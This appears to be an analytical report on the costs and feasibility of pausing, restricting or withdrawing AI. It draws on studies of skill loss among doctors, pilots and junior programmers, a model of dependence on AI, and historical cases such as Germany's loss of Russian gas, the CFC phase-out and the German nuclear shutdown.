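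Only one of these studies of unaided work followed people in their real jobs. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer service agents whose software suggested replies. During outages, agents who had used the software still handled conversations faster than they had before they got it, presumably because they had learned good answers from the suggestions. An agent who reads a suggestion and then deals with the customer is still practising the job, unlike someone who pastes in an answer.

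### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021 but switched it off on randomly chosen days for a trial. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

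Before doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 colonoscopies they performed on days without AI. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

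The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have changed between autumn and winter. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that other differences between the patients probably remained. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations.

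The results with AI switched on give another reason for doubt. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved on their own a few months earlier. In most trials, AI increases detection. Either the doctors had lost more skill than AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) per examination did not change.

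Two other studies found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent of examinations in the three periods, and the seven less experienced doctors did so in 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse in the last period than in the first.

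The Norwegian trial was too small to be conclusive. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, which is almost as large as the fall in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

The other reassuring study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered more than 4,700 colonoscopies at a single centre over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, reports that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better at finding them without AI, while weaker doctors neither improved nor declined. Some of the researchers had helped develop the software.

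These studies suggest that experienced doctors who keep practising this skill do not quickly lose it, or at least not much of it. Even in Poland, doctors did almost half of their examinations without AI after it was introduced. None of the studies covers doctors who had used AI on every patient for ten years, which is what a late withdrawal would involve. Scientific American reports a survey of American health workers in which 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

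### Fewer beginners

A profession that stops taking on beginners can also lose its skills, even if none of its members get worse. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used the payroll records of millions of American workers to show that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or growing. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Hosseini and Lichtinger similarly found that firms that adopted AI went on to employ fewer junior staff than other firms did, mostly because they hired fewer, not because they dismissed more.

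Other researchers have found little effect on employment or pay. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records, and ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than 1 per cent. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of American jobs was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet spread. In March 2026 two economists at Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory, found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers. They also found that young people were starting jobs in exposed occupations about 14 per cent less often than in 2022, but that result was barely statistically significant.

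These findings are compatible, because people in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce and hardly affect an average for all workers. AI may not be the cause of the fall in hiring, since interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Whatever the cause, the fall in hiring reduces the future supply of experts, because a programmer whom nobody hired in 2024 will not be a senior programmer in 2034.

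The shortage appears late and lasts a long time. Suppose a profession takes on 100 trainees a year, who train for five years and then work for thirty. It has 3,000 experts, with 100 joining and 100 retiring each year. In 2026 employers halve the intake because AI does the junior work. The number of experts holds steady for five years because trainees already in the system keep qualifying. From 2031 only 50 people qualify each year while 100 retire, so by the end of 2035 the profession has 2,750 experts. If society gives up AI then and employers immediately go back to 100 trainees a year, the profession still shrinks until the end of 2040, when it has 2,500. Employers could take on 200 trainees a year to catch up, but then fewer experts would have to teach twice as many people as before.

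In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five or ten years. Hospitals kept training them, and many were still short of radiologists nearly a decade later. If they had followed his advice, a generation of radiologists would never have been trained.

Employers have little reason to notice the problem in time. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* argues that AI's output appears to replace staff's abilities, so managers hire less. The missing abilities matter only when something unusual breaks and nobody understands the system well enough to repair it. Each firm also hopes to hire experts that other firms have trained. The paper reasons from incentives and has no hiring data of its own, but its argument fits the finding that firms adopting AI hired fewer juniors.

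Beginners who do get jobs may learn less from their colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with junior software developers, most of whom thought that learning with AI was faster but shallower. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues how to write something or which library to use, because AI told them. They still asked about business rules and the design of the whole system. One junior expected never to be "as good at programming as someone who grew up without artificial intelligence". So few interviews can't show whether that is true, and juniors have long looked up answers to coding questions on the web.

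### A model in which lost skill stays lost

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a mathematical model in which people become dependent on AI and cannot easily recover. It follows two quantities between 0 and 1. H is human skill, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Skill changes at the rate

α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, which depends on practice, so it stops when people delegate everything (D = 1). Learning also depends on existing skill, because people build new skills on old ones, and it slows as they approach mastery. The small number ε allows for some learning even when people have no existing skill, for example through schools. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more.

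Delegation changes at the rate

D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

K is the AI's capability, measured on the same scale as human skill (H). People delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others are delegating (δ). As they delegate, their skill declines, which widens the gap between K and H and makes delegating more attractive.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps at different levels of AI capability. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when capability was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a capability of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They therefore put the threshold at about 0.85, where slightly better AI can cause skill to collapse. The name "enrichment paradox" comes from a similar effect in ecology, where more food for the prey can destabilise both predator and prey populations.

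The exact threshold is very uncertain. In the equations alone, a fully skilled population becomes unstable only at K = 1. The simulation reaches its threshold earlier because random variation pushes people into dependence. It also starts everyone at a skill of about 0.8. The outcome depends on starting skill, so the threshold might differ if people began with more.

Park and colleagues compared AI's exam and benchmark scores with those of experts and estimated K at 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 two years later. On that measure, today's models are far past the threshold. But the tests of AI agents on real work show that a model can match lawyers in an exam and still fail at much of a lawyer's job, so K is probably lower in most workplaces.

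Recovery is slow because the rate of learning is multiplied by existing skill. With the paper's values, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, people at half of full skill (0.5) who do all the work themselves gain 0.0128 per unit of time. People with no skill gain 0.0005, about 25 times less. Solving the equation gives about 92 units of time for them to get from zero to 0.5, more than half of it spent reaching 0.1. Someone starting at 0.4 would reach 0.5 in about 8 units.

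Park and colleagues give a recovery time of about 2,000 time units in one place and 77.8 in another. They seem to have calculated the larger figure without accounting for how learning speeds up as skill returns. They also write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover, but the simulation's time units have no fixed length, so the model can't support that claim.

| Part of the model | What it rests on |
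|---|---|
| β, speed of forgetting | One result from each of four fields, plus school test scores |
| α, speed of learning | 0.05 in the recovery calculation, 1 when estimating β in the four fields, 0.013 from school test scores |
| ε, learning from nothing | Assumed |
| γ and δ, readiness to delegate | Assumed |
| K, AI capability | Benchmark scores |

Even the measured part is weak. Each of the four fields (schoolwork, colonoscopy, satellite navigation and flying) has one result and one unknown, so the equation can always be made to fit. For colonoscopy, the calculation assumes that the Polish doctors used AI continuously, but they did nearly half of their examinations without it. For flying, it treats the 38 per cent of pilots who failed a test as a 38 per cent loss of skill. The school data cover 15 countries and use internet use as a proxy for delegation, although many other things affected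 test scores between 2003 and 2022. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis that long-term studies have yet to test.

### Relearning

The assumption that people with no skill can hardly learn is wrong for individuals, since every surgeon started with none. Beginners learn quickly because someone teaches them, so the assumption is plausible only for a society that has also lost its teachers and textbooks. The parameter ε accounts for this in the model, and raising it from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the recovery time from 77.8 to 28 units.

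People also relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, as the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed in 1885 by memorising lists of syllables. Harry Bahrick (1984) tested 733 people who had studied Spanish at school up to fifty years earlier, and found that they forgot a good deal in the first three to six years, then almost nothing more for decades. In the model, by contrast, people who delegate everything keep forgetting until they have no skill left.

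Pilots are the closest comparison, because autopilots have done most of their flying for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with various systems switched off. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, though they were a little rusty. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. AI mostly takes over mental work, so this result suggests that people would have trouble taking that work back.

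Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, accept that people can relearn skills quickly, but argue that the delay can itself be the failure. A pilot whose autopilot fails in a storm has no time to retrain, whereas a translator who needs three months to recover their skills causes only a backlog. The argument therefore applies mainly to urgent work and to sudden withdrawals of AI. If a government announced a withdrawal two years ahead, pilots, doctors and translators could all retrain while AI was still doing the work.

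The US Naval Academy stopped requiring officers to learn navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellites had made it seem unnecessary, and brought the requirement back in 2015 because an enemy might disable the satellites. The gap was short enough that many older officers still remembered the method, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it. After sixty years with no one practicing or teaching the method, the Navy would have had to relearn it from books.

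### Ways to keep a skill alive

The most obvious remedy is to do some of the work without AI. In the model, with K at 0.9, working unaided one day in five raises final skill from 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92 per cent more capability, but it is still less than a third of full skill. Keeping just over half would take two days in five. The evidence from real work is mixed. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 airline pilots and found that how precisely they flew by hand depended more on recent practice than on the time since flight school. Since 2013, the American aviation regulator has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually in easy conditions. But if the fall in detection in Poland was real, doing almost half of the examinations without AI was not enough to prevent it.

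Regular practice without AI reduces output fairly little. If someone writes ten reports a day with AI and six without, working unaided one day in a five-day week reduces their weekly output from 50 reports to 46, or by 8 per cent. Enforcing that practice may be harder. In an early trial of their experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that 35 per cent of the programmers they had told not to use AI used it anyway. They eventually had to record participants' screens.

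Another remedy is to change how the AI helps. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students GPT-4 for maths practice. Students who could get answers directly scored 17 per cent lower on a later exam, taken without AI, than students who had practised without it. Those whose version gave hints written with teachers' help did about as well as the students who had practised without AI. This is the best evidence for any of the remedies because the researchers assigned the versions at random. But the study covered only four sessions with teenagers, and an employer that uses AI to save time may not want software that withholds the answer.

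To protect the supply of experts, somebody has to pay for beginners whom employers don't currently need. Governments already do this for doctors by funding hospital training places, and could do the same for translators or programmers. A small permanent staff who work without AI could teach others if society stopped using it.

Regular drills without any AI models would show whether efforts to preserve people's skills were working. Airlines regularly test their pilots in simulators, including on failures that most will never encounter. No published trial seems to have tested whether such drills preserve office workers' skills at tasks they have handed to AI.

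These remedies preserve skill, but they don't ensure that enough skilled people remain. Suppose a hospital's radiologists read a fifth of its scans without AI and stay good at it, while AI handles the rest. If the hospital has meanwhile halved its radiology staff, those who remain won't have time to read every scan once the AI is gone.

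## How societies gave up other useful technologies and supplies

No country has given up AI after relying on it for decades, but several have given up other things that whole industries depended on. Germany lost its Russian gas in 2022 and closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023. After a 1987 treaty, the world gradually stopped making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used to cool refrigerators and propel sprays from cans. People kept most of the heating, cooling and electricity they were used to, but the substitutes differed greatly in cost, and some were also harmful.

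### Russian gas in Germany

Before the war in Ukraine, Germany bought about 55 per cent of its gas from Russia, and gas supplied more than a quarter of its energy. Households heated their homes with it, and factories used it to melt glass and make ammonia. Most of the gas came by pipeline, and Germany had no terminal of its own for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which arrives by ship.

In March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Bachmann, Baqaee and other economists estimated in *What if?* that a sudden stop to Russian energy imports would reduce Germany's GDP by between 0.5 and 3 per cent. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6 to 12.7 per cent. The head of an industry-funded institute warned that unemployment could rise by up to 3 million, and Martin Brudermüller, chief executive of the chemical company BASF, asked, "Do we knowingly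 want to destroy our entire economy?" The government decided to keep buying Russian gas.

Russia then cut gas deliveries sharply in June 2022 and halted them through the main pipeline at the end of August. In *The Power of Substitution*, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) report that German output grew by nearly 2 per cent in 2022 as a whole, but shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and then stagnated.

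From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 per cent of what it normally used in those months. Other countries sold it extra gas equal to 33 per cent of normal use. About half of this came from Norway, and most of the rest was liquefied natural gas, which mainly arrived through ports in neighbouring countries. Germany also used 20 per cent less gas than usual. The extra imports and lower use more than covered the loss, and the surplus went into storage.

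Industry cut its gas use by 26 per cent and households cut theirs by 17 per cent. Some factories switched to other fuels; glassmakers, for example, converted furnaces to oil. Households turned down the heating. BASF made much less ammonia in Germany and brought it in from its plants abroad, in effect importing gas as ammonia. Energy-intensive industries produced almost 20 per cent less, but output in the rest of industry fell only slightly.

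Brudermüller may have been right that some of BASF's processes could not run without gas. Moll and colleagues argue that managers often judge by their own machines and overlook that customers can buy the product elsewhere. Managers also had an interest in keeping cheap gas. By July 2022 BASF was telling investors that its largest site could run on half its maximum gas demand. Likewise, a company may be right that its own software can't run without AI but wrong to conclude that the economy can't do without it.

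In a simple model by Moll and colleagues, gas accounts for 1 per cent of the economy's costs. If nothing could replace gas, losing 20 per cent of it would reduce output by 20 per cent. With even very limited substitution (an elasticity of 0.05), output falls by only 2.7 per cent. But the damage rises steeply as more gas is lost. Losing half of it reduces output by 36 per cent, and losing 80 per cent reduces output by 75 per cent. The small loss in the first case is therefore limited encouragement for a society that wants to give up AI. Substitution gets easier with time, so a gradual loss would do less damage than a sudden one.

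Germany replaced most of its Russian gas with gas from other suppliers, so its experience doesn't show what losing most of its gas would have done. Its situation was closer to losing Claude and switching to ChatGPT than to giving up AI.

Economists still disagree about what the cutoff cost. In *Can Price Controls Be Optimal?*, Krebs and Weber (2024) put the one-year loss from the energy crisis at about 4 per cent of GDP and find that by early 2024 real wages were 10 per cent below their pre-pandemic trend. They give the German government, which bought gas at almost any price, much of the credit for avoiding a shortage, and say losses could have been much larger if gas had run out.

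Both groups have forecasts to defend, since Moll and Schularick helped write the optimistic one and Krebs wrote one that predicted a loss of up to 12 per cent. Their estimates also differ in scope, because the 4 per cent covers the whole energy crisis, not just the loss of Russian gas. It also depends on how quickly Germany would otherwise have recovered from the pandemic. A loss of 1 to 4 per cent is plausible, but 12 per cent is implausible because it would mean that Germany had been about to grow by roughly that much.

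Gas also became far more expensive, and spending on it rose from about 1 to about 4 per cent of national expenditure. The government offset part of the increase with a credit based on each household's past gas use. If the price rose from 5 to 25 cents a unit, the bill for a household that used 10,000 units would rise from €500 to €2,500. The credit would reduce the bill to €1,460, but the household would still save 25 cents for each unit it didn't use.

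Germany adjusted in less than a year and had some warning. Moll and colleagues calculate that it could also have managed an earlier cutoff. If Russian gas had stopped on 1 April, German storage would still have been about 25 per cent full at the end of the winter, instead of 65 per cent.

### Chlorofluorocarbons and the Montreal Protocol

CFCs don't burn and are not very poisonous, so from around 1930 they replaced more dangerous refrigerants, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. Manufacturers later used them to propel sprays, make foam and clean circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985.

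Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required them to stop production almost entirely by 1996 and gave poorer countries until 2010.

For some uses, good substitutes existed long before the treaty. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, and manufacturers switched to pumps and to cheap gases such as butane. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration. Chemists knew of HFC-134a, a compound that does not damage ozone, but nobody was making it on a commercial scale, and it needed years of safety testing.

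The treaty gave companies a reason to do that work. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when it saw no market for them. In 1986 it said it could supply them in about five years if regulation created demand. The first commercial plants for HFC-134a opened around the end of 1990, and carmakers soon adopted it for air conditioning.

Many users of ozone-depleting chemicals found they didn't need a similar chemical to replace them. Electronics companies cleaned circuit boards with water or with solvents made from citrus peel, or changed their soldering so the boards needed no cleaning. The Canadian company Northern Telecom spent about $1 million on the change and saved about $4 million. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported in 2005 that other fluorocarbons had replaced only about a fifth of the ozone-depleting chemicals the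 world would otherwise have used.

This helped make the transition cheaper than expected. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that halving CFC use would cost $3.55 per kilogram avoided. By 1993 the goal had become eliminating CFCs by 1996, yet the estimate had fallen to $2.45. A 1997 study for the Canadian government put the worldwide cost at $235 billion between 1987 and 2060. That averages about $3 billion a year, or roughly 0.01 per cent of world output at the time.

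Some people paid more than the average suggests. The treaty allowed exemptions for asthma inhalers, and American patients could buy the most common type with CFCs until the end of 2008. Patents protected the CFC-free replacements, and Anupam Jena and colleagues found in 2015 that insured patients' average payment for an inhaler had risen from about $14 in 2004 to $25 just after the ban.

An American industry group had warned that equipment worth $135 billion depended on CFCs. But the Montreal Protocol restricted the production of CFCs and let owners keep their existing refrigerators until they wore out. That made it much less disruptive than withdrawing AI would be. The HFCs that replaced many CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

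### German nuclear power

Nuclear power stations supplied roughly a quarter of Germany's electricity until 2011. After the Fukushima accident in Japan that March, the government closed eight of the seventeen reactors within months. The last three shut in April 2023. Germany kept the function the reactors had performed, a reliable supply of electricity, but it replaced part of their output by burning coal.

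To estimate what replaced nuclear power in Germany, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine-learning model to predict each power station's hourly output and compared its predictions with and without the nuclear closures. They needed a model because fuel prices, demand and the amount of wind and solar power were also changing, so a rise in a station's output after 2011 could not simply be attributed to the closures.

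They estimate that the closures reduced nuclear output by an average of 53 terawatt-hours a year up to 2017. Hard coal replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours of this, net imports about 10 and gas about 8. Lignite, a dirtier kind of coal, presumably replaced most of the rest. Wholesale electricity prices rose by 3.9 per cent.

Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. Valuing each life at $7.9 million, they calculated that these deaths accounted for $8.7 billion of a total annual cost of about $12 billion. Extra carbon emissions accounted for another $1.8 billion. In the version published in a journal in 2022, they gave a lower total of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, but still attributed most of it to deaths from air pollution.

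The main difficulty is knowing what Germany would have built if it had kept its reactors. Its renewable capacity more than doubled between 2010 and 2017. If the closures caused much of that growth, wind and solar replaced some of the nuclear power, and the harm was smaller. Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30 to 35 per cent after deciding to close the reactors. In the working paper, Jarvis and colleagues counted the higher target as up to 30 terawatt-hours of extra renewable power by 2017, more than half the average nuclear loss. Deschenes (2022) writes in *Out of phase* that coal and imports were still the main replacements after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

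Estimates of total deaths vary widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a 2025 preprint, attributes 5,800 avoidable deaths to the policy, about five years' worth at the working paper's rate. The pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet (2026) puts the number at 24,000. It assumes that fossil fuels replaced almost all the lost electricity, and that nearly all of this fossil-fuel generation was coal until 2023. Jarvis and colleagues attributed only about half of the replacement to hard coal and a fifth to imports, so WePlanet's figure is probably too high.

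After the 2011 nuclear shutdown, German air improved less than it would have otherwise, but it did not get dirtier overall. Renuart and Li, in *Environmental impact of 2011 Germany's nuclear shutdown*, compared Germany with a weighted average of other European countries chosen to resemble it. Between 2010 and 2015, nitrogen oxide emissions fell by 7 per cent in Germany and by 14 per cent in the comparison. Few people noticed the harm, perhaps partly because emissions were still falling. In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of Germans supported the phase-out.

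Closing the reactors also reduced the risk of an accident and the amount of nuclear waste. Jarvis and colleagues think these benefits are much smaller than the cost, but accidents on the scale of Fukushima are so rare that their probability is hard to estimate. People who want to give up AI to avoid a catastrophe face the same problem, because they have to weigh the deaths a worse substitute would cause every year against a catastrophe that may never happen.

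Replacing AI with people would also cause harm where the results were worse. In the Swedish screening trial, for example, radiologists found fewer cancers without AI. Replacement could instead reduce harm if people made fewer mistakes than the AI.

### How AI differs

How easily a society can give something up depends on whether a substitute is ready, whether its supply can grow, whether the thing given up keeps improving, and whether rivals keep using it. In most of these respects, AI is harder to give up than gas, CFCs or nuclear power.

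| | Russian gas | CFCs | Nuclear power | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a substitute ready? | Yes, at a high price | For some uses | Yes, mostly coal | For work people still know how to do |
| Can it grow? | Quickly, by taking gas from other buyers | Yes, in a few years | Yes, with existing plants and new renewables | Slowly, by training people |
| Does the thing forgone keep improving? | No | Hardly | Slowly | Very fast |
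| Do rivals keep using it? | Yes | Eventually almost none | Yes | Yes, unless they agree to stop |

Norwegian gas does the same job as Russian gas, and electricity from coal powers a lamp as well as electricity from any other source. The replacements for AI vary more in how well they work. A human translator may do a better or worse job than translation software, and no staff could replace a web search engine. CFCs are the closest parallel in this respect, because some uses were harder to replace than others. Butane worked in spray cans but was a poor choice for many other uses. A restriction on AI could similarly begin with work that people can readily take back and allow more time for the rest.

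Germany replaced its nuclear power quickly because its existing coal plants could run for more hours. It could also get LNG quickly because ships could change course. Some of that gas would otherwise have gone to other countries, so not every country could have done this at once. The supply of translators is limited in the same way, since one country can hire them from abroad but the whole world can't. Chemical companies, however, could build factories to make as much HFC-134a as customers wanted. DuPont also had a reason to help because it could sell the replacement, whereas an AI company would earn nothing from the translators who took over its work.

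The loss of Russian gas became easier for Germany to bear over time, because households could insulate their homes and factories could replace their equipment, while the gas got no better. A society without AI could also adapt, but AI would keep getting better and cheaper elsewhere. Suppose a country gives up AI for a task when AI costs a fifth as much as a person. If AI's price kept falling 13-fold a year, AI would cost about a thousandth as much as the person two years later. The saving the country missed on that task would grow only from 80 to 99.9 per cent of the person's pay. It would lose more by going without the new things AI had become able to do. If every country stopped improving AI, this difference from gas would largely disappear.

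The Montreal Protocol is the best example of rivals giving something up together. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined. It also gave poorer countries extra time to phase them out, and a fund paid for much of their switch to substitutes. Every UN member eventually joined. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Scientists could detect these emissions by measuring the air. Secret use of AI leaves no such trace, so inspectors would have to monitor chips and data centres.

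CFCs also gave no country a military advantage, so governments risked little by giving them up. Advanced AI might give a rival such an advantage, and a country that gave up AI on its own could not offset that advantage by buying foreign goods.

Buying from abroad would make it much easier to give up AI for ordinary work. BASF replaced its own ammonia with imports, and Germany replaced some of its nuclear electricity with power from its neighbours. A country that banned AI could likewise import translations and software that foreign companies had made with AI. It would keep many functions at little cost, but if it had banned AI because it feared advanced AI, it would still be paying other countries to develop the technology.

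## What this implies for pausing, restricting or abandoning AI

Most people who campaign against advanced AI are not asking anyone to give up the AI they already use. PauseAI's *The feasibility of a Pause* counts this as a political advantage. The group wants to stop only the development of more powerful systems, so it expects little resistance from people who enjoy today's products. Because a freeze keeps present functions, campaigners need the four-step argument only if they want to restrict or withdraw existing AI.

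PauseAI's historical examples also fit a freeze best. It lists treaties against biological weapons, weather warfare and weapons of mass destruction in space, and adds that nobody has verifiably cloned a human being, although only about 60 countries have banned human cloning. Hardly anyone relied on any of these. The Montreal Protocol is the main case on the list in which ordinary people had to stop using something.

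Heninger's example of American nuclear power is also a freeze, because the existing reactors kept running. Heninger thinks regulators can stop innovation much more easily than they can stop the spread of something that already works, since other countries can copy a finished design. If so, a freeze is more likely to succeed than a withdrawal. The evidence for lasting success is weaker. Most of Heninger's cases cover about 50 years, and the Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons but kept developing them.

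### Keeping old models while stopping new ones

The chips that run today's models can also train new ones, so inspectors have to tell the two uses apart. To avoid this, *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) proposes that factories stop making chips that can train AI and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can only run approved models. Anyone who stole or smuggled these chips could not use them to build a more capable system.

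Governments would also have to replace the chips that companies already own. If they collected old chips faster than factories could make new ones, AI services would shrink for a while, and the freeze would begin as a partial withdrawal. Someone would have to approve every update, including the retrained spam filters that governments would need to allow during a freeze.

Krueger reports that governments could find and control more than 99.9 per cent of existing AI chips. Even if that is right, the remainder could matter. If the world has 20 million advanced chips, 0.1 per cent is 20,000, which is not far below the number that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4 in 2022. That would be too few to compete with today's leading developers, but it might be enough to keep a secret research programme going.

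The wording of a law can also turn a freeze into something broader. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a 3 September press release from US senator Bernie Sanders's office, announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Most people use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is far better than humans at nearly everything. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, extends the term to any AI that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill would ban deploying such systems as well as developing them. A court could decide that this definition covers models that hundreds of millions of people already use. The bill would then withdraw those models, though the sponsors probably don't intend that.

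### Pausing electricity in 1880

Many supporters of a pause say that they favour technology and economic growth and are making a single exception for AI. Matthew Barnett replies to them by comparing AI with electricity. If AI multiplies growth as he expects, it will become the source of nearly all new technology and most improvements in living standards, so the exception would cover almost everything they say they favour.

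After ten years, an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year is 1.2 times its original size, and one that grows by 20 per cent a year is 6.2 times. If Barnett is right about growth, a ten-year freeze would leave people about a fifth as rich as they could have been.

How much of this growth a freeze would prevent depends on what existing models can still do. *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026), an investor's forecast, predicts that robots would advance about as fast with a pause as without one, because current AI already has nearly enough general intelligence and the remaining problems are ordinary engineering. One reader told Barnett that growth would rise comfortably above 5 per cent a year even if AI stopped improving in 2027. Barnett doubts this because most proposals for a pause limit the supply of chips, which developers need to train robots in simulated worlds. A commenter on *Financial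 costs of an AI pause* points out that money leaving AI would go elsewhere, so the economy would not lose all of the investment.

Heninger questions whether AI is as central as Barnett thinks. People near San Francisco may overrate AI, just as people in Detroit in 1950 probably overrated cars. Heninger notes that the whole information sector, including newspapers and television, produces only 5.5 per cent of American output. That is weak evidence, because electricity's share is small too. Current figures can't settle the question, since Barnett's argument is about systems that don't exist yet.

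The larger weakness of the comparison is that electricity could not have killed everyone. Barnett addresses this in a separate argument. He writes that farming destroyed the hunter-gatherers' world but the wider world carried on, and he thinks AI systems could be successors whose lives matter too. That argument will do little to reassure readers who care mainly about people now alive.

Even for them, though, waiting means going without AI's benefits for years. Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years, AI would make each year worth twice as much, and going ahead now has a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone at once. If a year without AI counts as 1, going ahead now is worth 0.85 × 40 × 2, or 68. Waiting ten years is worth 10 for the wait plus up to 60 for the 30 years afterwards, depending on the remaining risk. Waiting is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from 15 per cent to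 about 3 per cent. If AI would make each year worth only 1.5 times as much, cutting the risk to about 9 per cent would be enough.

The answer changes completely if future generations count as much as people alive today, so two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about a freeze. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation that a delay of more than 10 million years could be worth it to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Barnett rejects several of its assumptions, including that the people alive today are replaceable.

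A restriction gives up much less than a freeze. If a country bans AI from diagnosing patients, AI can still design drugs and robots there, so the loss stays mostly within one field. A withdrawal gives up all the future growth that a freeze does, as well as the functions AI already performs. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest against a withdrawal, although he aimed it at a pause.

### How long a freeze would last, and when it should start

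Temporary bans often outlast their original purpose. Barnett notes that Germany's nuclear phase-out grew out of a suspension meant to last three months. He puts the chance of long-lasting, open-ended legal limits on advanced AI at 10 to 50 per cent. He expects regulators to keep extending a pause because nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe.

Barnett also doubts that governments could enforce a long pause without a global police state. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, that trend would cancel the increase within about a decade. Better algorithms could offset it sooner. Barnett cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given result in computer vision was halving every nine months, a rate that would offset the increase in under three years.

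These figures assume that progress continues during the ban. Heninger expects algorithms to improve much more slowly once investors and researchers have left for other industries. Chips might not improve at all, because only a few factories make the best ones. Peter Barnett thinks this concentration greatly helps governments, and that new chips are much easier to track than those already sold. Matthew Barnett's objection is therefore stronger against a ban of several decades than against one of ten years.

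A pause can also increase the danger if it comes too late. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses development for 12 months while its computing power keeps growing. During the pause, the laboratory keeps using its latest AI model, which carries some risk. Afterwards, the risk is lower than it would have been without the pause. A pause at the start of the scenario adds 0.028 to the accumulated risk while it lasts and subtracts 0.201 later. The two effects are equal if the pause begins at month 12.8. Any later pause increases the total risk, because the AI model in use by then is more dangerous.

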